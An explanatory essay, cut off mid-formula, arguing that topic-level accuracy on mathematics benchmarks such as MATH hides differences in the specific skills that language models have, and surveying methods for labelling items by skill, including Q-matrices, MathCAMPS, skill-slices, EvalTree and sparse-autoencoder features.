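# Why topic-level accuracy is too coarse a measure of mathematical ability in language models

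## What does a topic score on a mathematics benchmark tell us?

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called *items*, with known answers. Researchers give the items to a language model (a program such as GPT or Claude that produces text) to measure how well it does mathematics. They usually report the percentage of items the model answered correctly, and often a separate percentage for each subject, such as algebra or geometry. Some researchers want scores for each skill instead. They argue that a subject requires many abilities and that the same ability is used in many subjects. Others suspect that skill scores are too noisy, or too closely correlated with the overall score, to add any information.

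### How MATH works

The standard example is the MATH benchmark. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, with 5,000 reserved for testing. Each problem has a worked solution, a final answer, a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and one of seven subject labels: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus, geometry, number theory, or counting and probability.

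The levels are relative to the subject, with level 1 for its easiest problems for humans and level 5 for its hardest, so a level-5 prealgebra problem may well be easier than a level-3 precalculus problem. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on how models reason under a limit on output length, therefore treats subject and difficulty as different aspects of a problem.

Only the final answer is graded. The model writes it inside a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, ignoring differences of form such as 0.5 versus 1/2 or the order of a polynomial's factors. A model that uses a sound method but makes a slip in the last line scores zero, just as it would if it had written nonsense.

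The choice of checking program somewhat affects the scores. For *MATH Level 5*, the research group Epoch AI runs three checkers side by side: a plain text comparison, an algebra program that treats 5/2 and 2.5 as equal, and a second language model that checks whether two answers match. For its *MATH 500* leaderboard, the testing company Vals AI uses a checker from another project because it found the original one less reliable at extracting answers.

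The arithmetic is simple. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. With $n$ items in the benchmark, the *overall score* is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

The *topic score* for a subject $t$ is the same average over the $n_t$ items that carry that subject's label:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i \in t} x_i .$$

The overall score is an average of the topic scores, weighted by the number of problems in each topic. In 2021, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, had an overall score of 5.2%, while the unweighted mean of its seven topic scores was 4.9%.

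Topic scores sometimes reveal things that the overall score cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a smaller version of GPT-3 given a few solved examples in the prompt with the same model after further training on MATH problems. The training raised its overall score from 3.0% to 5.6%, but its geometry score rose from 1.0% to 7.1% while its counting and probability score fell from 4.5% to 4.1%.

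Several explanations fit a model's geometry score on MATH equally well. The model may have learned to read the drawing-language code that MATH uses for diagrams, facts about triangles and circles, or merely the form in which geometry answers should appear.

The same difficulty arises with people. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors. A table of results by subject would have counted those errors against whatever subjects the two problems belonged to.

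### Skills, and how to attach them to items

A *skill* is something a solver must be able to do in order to solve certain items. Here is an algebra problem that needs three of them:

> A stone thrown upward is 20*t* − 5*t*² metres high after *t* seconds. It passes a height of 12 metres twice. What is the sum of the squares of the two times?

The solver first has to turn the story into an equation, 5*t*² − 20*t* + 12 = 0. The solver then applies a known theorem, Vieta's formulas, which gives the sum and product of a quadratic's two roots directly from its coefficients, here 20/5 = 4 and 12/5. Finally, the solver calculates the sum of the squares of the roots, which equals the square of their sum minus twice their product, or 16 − 24/5 = 56/5.

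Each step can fail separately. A solver who wrongly uses the moments when the stone is on the ground gets 16. A solver who forgets to divide the product by 5 gets −8, which is impossible for a sum of squares. Another solver may do everything right until the final subtraction. The benchmark records 0 for all of them, and the algebra score falls by the same amount each time. (A solver could also find the two times with the quadratic formula and never use Vieta's, so the list of skills depends partly on the route.)

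Researchers record which skills each item needs in a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the item needs the skill and 0 if it does not. The table below adds two simpler items to the stone problem. Its subject column is for comparison and is not part of the Q-matrix.

| Item | Subject | Set up an equation | Vieta's formulas | Calculate with fractions |
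|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The stone problem | Algebra | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. The roots of *x*² − 6*x* + 4 = 0 are *r* and *s*. Find *r* + *s*. | Algebra | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C. A rectangle is three times as long as it is wide, and its perimeter is 5. Find its area. | Geometry | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a model solves B and fails A. Its algebra score on these items is 50%. Success on B makes it less likely that Vieta's formulas caused the failure on A, so the equation and the fractions are the more likely causes. Item C needs exactly those two skills, which makes it the obvious item to check next, but the algebra score leaves it out because it is a geometry item. A wrong answer on C would strengthen the suspicion about these two skills, but telling them apart would take an item that requires only one of them. Statistical models called cognitive diagnosis models make this kind of inference over many items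 at once.

Subject labels form a very restricted Q-matrix, with one column per subject and exactly one 1 in each row. A *skill profile* is a list of estimates, one for each column of a fuller Q-matrix, and a *skill-resolved evaluation* is one that reports such a profile.

People don't agree on what counts as a skill, but the argument so far assumes they do. *GAUSS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark with twelve skills, ranging from recalling theorems to symbolic manipulation to creativity. These are different kinds of things, which matters when someone has to fill in the table.

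Some skills are narrow pieces of content, such as Vieta's formulas. Deciding whether an item requires one is fairly easy, and so is writing more items that do. But there are many such skills. For a set of practice problems that accompanies MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote 100 scripts for separate concepts, including modular inverses and the Chinese remainder theorem, and took another 693 exercise types from the teaching site Khan Academy. A Q-matrix with a column for each of these would have few test items in most columns.

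Some skills are processes, such as manipulating symbols or checking an argument, and many of these are needed too often to be scored separately. Almost every competition problem involves some symbolic manipulation, and if every problem in a benchmark requires a skill, a model's accuracy on the problems that require it is the same as its overall score.

Creativity is better described as a broad disposition, and a table of 0s and 1s probably can't represent it. Whether an item "needs creativity" depends on the solver's past as well as on the item, because a solver who has seen the necessary trick before can remember it instead of inventing it.

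### The complaint about resolution

Zhang and colleagues write that most existing benchmarks report only top-level accuracy, a fault they call "low skill resolution". They give the example of an algebra problem that may draw on known theorems, symbolic computation, proof writing and intuitive judgment. We can't tell from the result which of these the model managed.

MATH divides its problems into seven subjects and five difficulty levels, so anyone can report a score for each of the 35 categories. Even these scores are too coarse to show which skill a model lacks. A level-5 algebra problem can involve an equation, a theorem and a calculation, but a wrong answer gets a single zero, whichever part caused the error.

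MATH records only final answers, so it provides no evidence about whether a model can write a proof, and relabelling its items won't change that. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of about 120 papers, also stress the gap between checking a final answer and checking the steps that led to it. A Q-matrix can help when a benchmark has averaged over skills, but if the scoring never recorded the relevant behaviour, the benchmark needs new items or a new way of grading.

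Topic scores also have advantages that critics tend to discuss only briefly. They take little work to produce because each item comes with a subject label, a program grades the answers, and nobody has to decide what knowledge each item requires. They can be compared across models because models tested since 2021 have answered the same items under the same seven subject headings. They are also easy to reproduce because the test set is public and each score is a simple average.

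Scores reported for the same benchmark are not always comparable. A "MATH score" can refer to all 5,000 test items, the 1,324 level-5 items that Epoch AI uses, or the sample of 500 that Vals AI uses. Even so, these scores are easier to compare than skill profiles, so a skill profile needs some other advantage.

### Scores near the ceiling

When MATH appeared, the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9% overall. They estimated that, if the trend of the time continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical. By January 2026, the three best models on the 500-problem sample were Gemini 3 Pro (96.4%), Grok 4 (96.2%) and GPT-5 (96.0%). Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

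Models have also come close to the maximum score on the AIME. When Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which covers the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, closed in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 98.1% and two other models were tied at 96.9%.

FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, was meant to stay difficult for longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* counts 338 problems, including 43 exceptionally hard ones that make up Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for the model of that name, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the Tier 4 problems private, and solving 40 out of 41 gives a score of 97.6%.

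*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as *saturated* when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They add that saturation is not a defect if the models have really mastered the task.

The standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ items, a measure of how far chance in the selection of items could move it, is roughly

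$$\mathrm{SE}(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} .$$

For the first and third models on the MATH sample, the standard error is a little under one percentage point each, and about 1.2 points for the difference between them. The observed difference is only 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. Akhtar and colleagues replace $n$ with a smaller effective number of items, which makes the uncertainty larger. On Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra's 24-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is more than three standard errors, so those two models can be told apart. Its ten-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is less than two standard errors, which is weak evidence of a difference.

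A finer breakdown does not recover the information missing from the overall score. The top model made 18 errors on the 500-item MATH sample, an average of fewer than three in each of the seven subjects. If 200 of the items need a given skill, the model's score on those items cannot be lower than 91%, even if all 18 errors fall among them. Two models with so few errors will therefore have nearly the same score on every common skill, however the Q-matrix assigns skills to items.

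A high topic score does not rule out a weakness in a rarely tested skill. If only ten items need that skill, a model could fail all ten and still score above 96% overall. But ten items give only a rough measure of such a weakness.

Faulty problems make topic scores even harder to interpret. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. A few wrong answer keys matter little when a model misses hundreds of problems, but when it misses only one or two, those misses may well be due to errors in the benchmark rather than a lack of skill.

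Benchmark designers have responded mainly with harder problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents 68 problems that were open in August 2026, each stated in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The benchmark leaves room for scores to rise and tests whole arguments instead of final answers, but with only 68 problems, there are few per subject and even fewer per skill.

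## Can two models with the same score have different skills?

Two models can get the same topic score with very different skills, because many combinations of skill levels produce the same score. Only experiments can show how much real models with equal scores differ, and the most detailed ones used models that are now more than two years old.

### Three models with the same algebra score

Imagine an algebra test with 100 items. Forty of them need only skill A, which might be setting up equations. Forty need only skill B, say calculating with fractions, and twenty need both. Let $a$ be a model's success rate on the items that need only A, and $b$ its success rate on the items that need only B. If its lapses in one skill are unrelated to its lapses in the other, its success rate on the last twenty items is the product $ab$. Its expected score out of 100 is then

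$$S = 40a + 40b + 20ab .$$

Model X is good at A (95%) and poor at B (50%), and Model Y is the reverse. Model Z is mediocre at both (about 71.6% on each). The table gives the expected number of items each model solves, rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | A only (40 items) | B only (40 items) | Both (20 items) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 38.0 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 67.5 |
| Y | 20.0 | 38.0 | 9.5 | 67.5 |
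| Z | 28.6 | 28.6 | 10.2 | 67.5 |

Suppose a second algebra test has 70 items that need only A, 10 that need only B and 20 that need both. X's expected score would rise to 81% and Y's would fall to 54%, while Z's would stay at 67.5%. X and Y, which had the same expected score on the first test, would be 27 points apart on the second only because it has a different mix of algebra problems.

The score limits how low each skill can be. A model that scores 100% on A would need about 46% on B to reach 67.5% on the first test, so each skill must be somewhere between about 46% and 100%. A higher score narrows this range, as with the best models on the MATH sample. Two models with the same score can differ most in their skills when that score is in the middle of the scale.

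If we have only a model's total score, its skill profile is what statisticians call *unidentified*, because different profiles would have produced the same total. A second total can help if the second test mixes the skills differently. Subtracting X's first score from its second gives 30(*a* − *b*) = 13.5, so X is 45 points better at A than at B, and substituting that difference into either equation gives both values. But this works only because there are two skills and we know how many items need each. A benchmark with seven topic scores and several dozen skills gives far too few equations to solve for each skill.

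Someone with the individual answers and a correct Q-matrix would see that X solved 95% of the items for A and 50% of the items for B on the first test. Adding the answers up into a single score loses this information.

The argument is a good reason to look at skills separately, but the example's figures are made up, so they don't show that real models differ as much as X and Y. If training that improves A always improves B by a similar amount, every real model will look like Z, and an experienced person could guess its skill profile from its score quite well.

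### Bugs in school arithmetic

Teachers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published a study of pupils' systematic errors in arithmetic, which they called *bugs*. They and four colleagues had described the approach in a 1977 technical report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*.

One example is a pupil who gets two additions out of five right. He correctly adds 41 + 9 and 216 + 13, but he thinks 328 + 917 is 1345, which is 100 too many. In the units column he gets 15, writes 5 and carries 1. He correctly adds the carried 1 in the tens column, but then adds it again in the hundreds column. A child who keeps track of carries on his fingers and forgets to fold them down again would make the same mistake.

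Another pupil wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit. For 27,493 + 1,509 he wrote 28,991, with a 1 at the end because 3 + 9 is 12. His teacher believed for much of the school year that his mistakes were random. Once the researchers had found the rule, they could explain his errors in other topics too. In multiplication, he worked out 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote down the 4. In one word problem, he had to find the total length of a family's trip when they had travelled 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. He knew to add the two numbers but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he was bad at word problems too.

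This example shows why topic scores are too coarse. A report by topic would have shown three weaknesses, in addition, multiplication and word problems. The pupil had other faults in multiplication, but a single mistaken rule caused many of his errors, and his teacher had no reason to give him extra practice with word problems.

The two bugs also give a human version of models X and Y. Suppose a test consists of sums without carrying and three-digit sums that carry out of the units column. Both pupils get the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so they get the same mark. Their marks would differ if the test also included two-digit sums such as 47 + 38. The first pupil would correctly get 85, because there is no later column in which to add the carry again, but the second would get 71.

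Brown and colleagues found that pupils are usually good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. The researchers could identify a pupil's wrong procedure because they looked at what the wrong answers were. Suppose two pupils get carrying wrong in different ways. A Q-matrix with a column for carrying, filled in from answers marked right or wrong, would probably give both a low estimate for carrying without showing the difference between them. So a skill profile can be too coarse in the same way as a topic score. Brown and colleagues similarly criticized the statistical models of their day, which described a pupil with a small, fixed set of numbers.

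The researchers later extended the work to thousands of pupils. In a paper on predicting which bugs will occur, Brown and VanLehn describe two programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, that diagnose systematic errors and had helped them compile an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. The catalogue is good evidence that one low mark can have many causes. We can't infer from it whether language models have stable bugs of this kind, since a pupil who applies a memorised written method may fail much more consistently than a language model.

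### Gemma 7B and phi-2

Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *MathCAMPS*, looked for such differences among language models. They started from the Common Core, a school curriculum used in 41 American states. It consists of *standards*, each describing something pupils should learn to do in a particular grade. One first-grade standard is solving word problems with addition and subtraction within 20. From the 229 standards for kindergarten to eighth grade, the researchers chose 44 for which a program could generate problems with a short written answer, leaving out those about understanding concepts or reading diagrams.

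Each standard has a grammar, a set of rules that a program uses to assemble random problems in symbols. Filters reject unsuitable problems, such as one for the first-grade standard whose working includes a number above 20. Another program computes the answer. GPT-4 then turns the symbols into a short story, for instance about a pirate ship.

GPT-4 sometimes wrote a story that didn't match the symbols. To catch these cases, the researchers had it translate each story back into symbols without seeing the original, and they discarded the problem if the two versions had different answers. They also checked 245 stories by hand. Thirty were unfaithful, and the test removed 25 of them, along with seven faithful ones.

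Because the skill comes first and the item second, nobody has to work out afterwards what an item was meant to test. The finished benchmark had 4,900 problems, or about 110 per standard on average, and the researchers gave it to 23 models. Two of the smaller ones, Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2, provide the most striking comparison:

| Items | Gemma 7B | phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 63% |
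| All fourth-grade standards | 47% | 46% |
| Standard 4.NBT.B.4 ("multi-digit multiplication") | 94% | 22% |
| Standard 4.NF.A.2 (comparing two fractions) | 19% | 90% |

Both are fourth-grade skills, and the two models' averages in that grade are only one point apart. This closely resembles the invented example of X and Y, but the gaps are even larger.

However, Mishra and colleagues describe standard 4.NBT.B.4 as multi-digit multiplication in their discussion, but as multi-digit addition and subtraction in one of their tables. The models clearly performed very differently on these items, but it is less clear which of these skills the items required.

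The researchers chose this pair of models and these two skills after seeing all the results. With 23 models and 44 standards, there are more than 10,000 possible comparisons between two models on one skill, and some will show large gaps by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain the 72-point gap on the first skill, however, because with about 110 items per standard, that gap is around 16 standard errors. Gemma and phi-2 did have different profiles, but we can't use this pair to estimate how much two models with equal scores usually differ, because it was picked for being extreme.

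The example is also weaker evidence against topic scores than against overall scores. One standard covers whole numbers and the other covers fractions, so a benchmark that scored those topics separately would have exposed much of the difference. But a single score for fractions would still combine skills that a model may have to different degrees. For example, phi-2 got 90% on comparing fractions but only 57% on a standard about multiplying them.

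Two stronger models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored 89% and 86% overall. On word problems about adding and subtracting fractions, Opus scored 70% and Sonnet 34%. Here too, Mishra and colleagues chose the skill because of the gap.

They also found that one model was better on all the standards in only 23% of pairs, and they conclude that the ranking of models depends largely on which skills we choose to test. This statistic isn't selective, since it covers every pair of models, but the criterion is very demanding. Suppose one model is truly better at everything and has a 95% chance of scoring higher on any given standard. If the standards are independent, its chance of scoring higher on all 44 is only about 10%. So we would expect a low percentage even if most models had similar relative strengths and weaknesses and differed mainly in overall ability.

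The changes in rank are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Llemma 34B was 13th overall but first on a kindergarten standard, finding the number that makes ten when added to a given number. Gemini 1.5 Pro was third overall and 19th on the same standard. Most of the models got over 90% of the kindergarten problems right, so a few errors could move a model many places. GPT-4o fell from first overall to 22nd on pairs of simultaneous equations because it tended to replace fractions with decimal approximations. This is a weakness if we want exact answers, but it would be misleading to say that the model couldn't solve simultaneous equations.

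Even models with the same score on one narrow skill can differ. Mishra and colleagues asked follow-up questions after a correct answer, changing one of the numbers or adding new information. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B both scored 91% on adding and subtracting decimals. When the researchers counted a problem only if the model had also answered its follow-ups correctly, Mistral's score fell to 50% and Gemma's to 32%. These are extreme cases, because the paper lists the skill with the largest fall for each model. The follow-ups require much the same mathematics, but the model has to keep track of a longer conversation. A skill score is an average over items, like a topic score, so the same algebra applies to it.

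### Skills read from written solutions

Generating new items for each skill is practical for school arithmetic but much harder for university chemistry or competition geometry. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues instead labelled about 46,000 existing items from 12 benchmarks by skill in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024). Mathematics was only part of the collection, and most of the benchmarks included images.

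The researchers asked GPT-4o to write a detailed solution to each item, using one skill per step. After each step, it had to name the skill at several levels, from broad to narrow. For example, it labeled one step in reading sheet music "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". Broad names cover more items, which makes their scores more reliable, while narrow names identify the skill more precisely. A program then extracted the names and grouped all items with the same skill into a *skill-slice*.

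The solutions yielded about 128,000 distinct skill names. Most were too rare to be useful, but 278 applied to at least 100 items each. Merging near-duplicates such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation" raised the number of slices of that size to 332. Combining the twelve benchmarks produced 51% more slices than taking each one separately, because skills that are rare in one benchmark may add up to a large enough sample across all of them.

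GPT-4o could have named the wrong skills, so Moayeri and colleagues had three other models check its labels. Each model received an item and a list of skills, half from GPT-4o and half chosen at random from elsewhere in the collection, and marked which were relevant. The random skills were included to catch a model that approved everything. On average, the models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels. People who checked a smaller set of 640 skills accepted 95.7% and agreed with the models 92.8% of the time. The labels were about as likely to pass when GPT-4o had answered the item incorrectly, which matters because the most informative items are often ones that strong models get wrong.

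These checks are good evidence that the labeled skills are relevant, but they don't show that the skills are required, because a model being tested may solve the item another way. The checks also can't detect a required skill that GPT-4o left out.

The researchers compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of mid-2024. Their accuracies over the whole collection were within 0.4% of one another. But Gemini was, on average, 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. GPT-4o was 16.7% more accurate at identifying traffic signals.

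Moayeri and colleagues found these gaps by searching every slice of at least 100 items for the skills on which each model stood out most from the other two. Selection bias is a more serious concern here than it was for Gemma and phi-2. In a slice of exactly 100 items, with accuracies near 50% and unrelated errors, the gap between one model and the average of two others has a standard error of about six points. Among several hundred such slices, chance alone could produce a gap approaching 20 points. This is close to the worst case, since some slices are larger and hard items tend to be hard for all three models. Still, the 18% advantage in computing molar mass should not be treated as an unbiased estimate.

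The pattern of the gaps is more convincing than any single gap. Gemini's relative weaknesses were nearly all in law and its strengths were in mathematics and science, whereas GPT-4o did best on visual skills. Random errors would be more scattered, although some clustering arises because one item can belong to several legal slices. But chemistry and constitutional law are different subjects, so ordinary subject labels would have shown much of the same contrast without the skill labelling. The study is solid evidence that an overall score hides real differences, but it is much less informative about whether two models with equal *algebra* scores have different skills.

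The researchers also tested whether slice accuracies carry over to other items. They separated the items of MMLU Pro, a text-only benchmark, from the rest, and computed each model's accuracy for each skill in both sets. The two sets of accuracies had a correlation of at least 0.79 for all three models. This shows that the labels capture something stable, but that may only be how difficult each skill is. If one skill is easy for every model and another is hard, the correlation will be high even if the models' profiles are identical. To show that the models have different skills, the gaps between them would have to persist as well. The researchers came closer to testing this when they sent each item to the model with the best record on its skills, which raised overall accuracy by about 3%.

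### Are current models mainly good at counterexamples?

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns open research problems, and it is less detailed. In June, 30 mathematicians graded AI answers to ten research problems for First Proof. Johnson reported in the Washington Post article *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. That total would be the same whether one system solved all seven or each solved a different few. Only the results for individual systems can show whether they have different strengths, and ten problems would still be a small sample.

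People have also claimed that AI's recent successes in mathematics come mainly from skill at finding counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general statement. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every integer *n* from 0 to 39, but *n* = 40 gives 41², which disproves the statement that the formula always gives primes. Finding counterexamples might suit a machine that can try many candidates quickly. If the claim were right, a count of solved problems would greatly overstate the range of what AI can do.

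The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) offers a milder version. It sorts AI's advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. One example is the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem that had been open for 80 years when an OpenAI model disproved it in May.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested the stronger claim. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during the wave of AI results. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results. The share among human results over the past decade was a quarter. So djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples.

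Two counts of the problems that OpenAI reported solving or advancing in October show that counterexamples are a small minority of the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples and describes most of the results as general proofs. A rough keyword search in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, found about 50 (13%) whose abstracts mention a disproof or a counterexample. The exact share depends on how one classifies the results.

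Selection bias is not much of a concern here, because people were already arguing about counterexamples before djbinder looked at the data. It is more of a concern for the comparisons in MathCAMPS and the skill-slices study, which came from searching over many skills.

But the share of counterexamples among a model's successes depends both on how good the model is at finding them and on how many of the problems it attempted had one to find. Leech and colleagues put the number of problems that OpenAI gave its model at 4,000. Suppose 10% of those were conjectures with a counterexample within reach of a strong solver. Then the model's success rate on them was about 2.4 times its rate on the rest. If the figure was 30%, its success rate on them was only about 0.6 times its rate on the rest. Nobody knows the true figure, because most of the 4,000 problems are still open, so the same 21% share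 could reflect quite different levels of skill at finding counterexamples.

Counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's successes and a quarter of people's, so the claim that most of AI's successes are counterexamples is false. If both had faced the same mixture of true and false conjectures, the gap would suggest that AI leans slightly less towards counterexamples than people do. But the AI systems worked on what people had left unsolved, and mathematicians may already have found the easier counterexamples. I think the gap is too small to show a difference in either direction.

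The milder version of the essay's claim has not been refuted, because a result that isn't a counterexample may still be a new use of known methods. This version is hard to test, since someone has to judge how new each method is. It also matters less than it may seem. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. As Leech and colleagues note, the paper proves a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Still, it was the first result of its kind, and djbinder reports that a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

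These counts either compare AI with people or describe the output of a single unreleased model. To find out whether two current models with equal scores differ in this respect, researchers would have to give both the same true and false conjectures and compare their success rates on each kind.

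## Who decides which skills a problem needs, and are the labels right?

Every skill score depends on the labels that determine which items count towards it. Researchers get these labels from experts, language models, clusters of items, or a model's internal activity. Published checks suggest that most labels are relevant to their items, but provide little evidence about the skills the labels leave out.

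### Experts and curricula

Traditionally, experts fill in a Q-matrix by hand. They start with a list of skills, usually from a curriculum. For each item, they work out what a solver has to know or do, and enter a 1 under every listed skill the item needs. The columns have names that teachers recognise, and the experts don't need test results to produce the table.

The method is slow, and the experts can be wrong. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, describe an "expert blind spot", in which people who know a subject well overlook skills that have become automatic to them. Experts also often disagree about how to fill in the same row.

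Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, asked language models which misconceptions each item on a 26-item physics test about heat and temperature could reveal. With an early prompt, the models flagged misconceptions about heat whenever the word "temperature" appeared. The team then added stricter rules and examples worked out by five physics education researchers. They report that the best resulting Q-matrix fitted about 600 students' answers better than the experts' original. A better fit is some evidence for a Q-matrix, but a Q-matrix can predict answers well without listing the right skills.

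Tamboli and colleagues also describe a comparison on a 20-item reading test. The best language model's Q-matrix agreed with a validated one at a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was higher than any of the four human raters scored, but the other models did worse than the people, and newer versions scored lower when researchers repeated the test a year later. Results from 20 reading items can't settle how well models or people would label mathematics problems.

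Experts can also write the list of skills and have a language model match problems to it. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini 4,118 school problems with their solutions and had it label them using 480 concepts from New York State's mathematics standards. The full list was too long for one prompt, so the model first chose from 148 groups of concepts and then from the concepts in the groups it had chosen. It could not add concepts of its own, but it could answer that none fitted. The labelled problems had 1.07 concepts each on average, so nearly all had just one.

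### Asking a language model to name the skills

A language model can also write the list of skills. Much of the later work builds on *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024). In that study, GPT-4 gave one descriptive skill name and a reason for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. This produced about 5,000 different names, far too many to be useful.

One problem asks for the radius of a triangle's inscribed circle when the triangle's area and perimeter are numerically equal. GPT-4 labelled the skill "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation". It then grouped similar skill names, gave each group a broader name and relabelled every problem from the shorter list. The triangle problem's label became "understanding of triangles". Solving the problem requires knowing that the area is half the perimeter times the radius, which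 makes the radius 2, but the broader label doesn't indicate that this fact is needed.

The final list for MATH has 117 skills. Didolkar and colleagues assign each problem exactly one for simplicity, but acknowledge that problems often need secondary skills. Their Q-matrix therefore has a single 1 in each row, like the one formed by MATH's subject labels, but with 117 columns instead of seven.

They tested the labels by using them to choose worked examples for the prompt. GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the test problems when the examples had the same skill label as the problem, and 50.3% when they came only from the same subject. For Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, the figures were 28.4% and 26.1%. So the labels carry some information that the subject headings lack. But the experiment doesn't show that the labels name the skills a solver uses, because any labelling that groups similar problems should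 provide more helpful examples. Cui and colleagues later found that examples chosen for similar wording were also among the most helpful.

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) allow several skill labels per item in *SkillEval*. They asked GPT-4o mini for two to four labels for each of 9,523 items from five benchmarks, including MATH. Each label had to combine a mental process with subject matter, as in "factoring higher-degree polynomials over integers". This produced 13,276 different labels. A program converted each label into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merged labels with similar embeddings until 100 clusters remained. Each item has a 1 for every cluster that contains one of its labels.

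On average, an item has 2.9 phrases but belongs to only 1.5 clusters, because its phrases often fall in the same cluster. So even with this method, probably at least half of the items have only one label.

### Sorting items into a tree

Any fixed list of skills has a single level of detail, which may be too broad for one purpose and too narrow for another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, build a tree of capabilities instead. The inputs are a benchmark's items and one model's result on each. There are four steps:

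1. A language model describes the capability that each item tests, without mentioning the item's particular content.
2. An embedding program turns each description into numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the items into groups with similar descriptions. It tries several numbers of groups and keeps the division that separates them best, then divides each group again, until every item is on its own.
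4. Starting from the single items, a language model writes a description of each group that summarises the groups below it.

The output is a tree with an accuracy for every branch. To find weaknesses, the user chooses a threshold $\tau$, such as 50%. If the model solved $k$ of the $n$ items on a branch, the program calculates

$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\tau^{j}(1-\tau)^{n-j},$$

the probability of solving $k$ or fewer if the true success rate were $\tau$. With a threshold of 50%, 20 correct answers out of 50 give a *p* of about 10%, which is weak evidence. The same accuracy on 200 items gives about 0.3%.

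The program reports a weak branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. Otherwise it searches further down. If a model does badly in algebra overall but handles basic operations well, the report might name abstract algebra instead of algebra. The program tests many branches, so some will look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this directly but suggest adjusting the threshold.

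On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items on calculating combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". The tree can show differences at several levels of detail, but each item belongs to only one branch at each level. The stone problem from the first section could go under quadratic equations or calculations involving fractions, but not both.

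### Reading concepts from a model's activations

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) derives its labels from a model's internal activity as it reads an item. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Each number usually helps represent several unrelated things, so people can't interpret the numbers one by one.

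A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to convert these activations into a much longer list of features and then reconstruct the originals from that list. Training also penalises having many features active at once, so each token activates only a few, and many features each respond to a single recognisable thing, such as the notation for derivatives. Another language model names each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing a short description. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has about 65,000 features.

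Let $s_{c,i}$ be the average activation of feature $c$ over the tokens of item $i$, and let $m_i$ be the model's score on that item. The feature's score on the benchmark is

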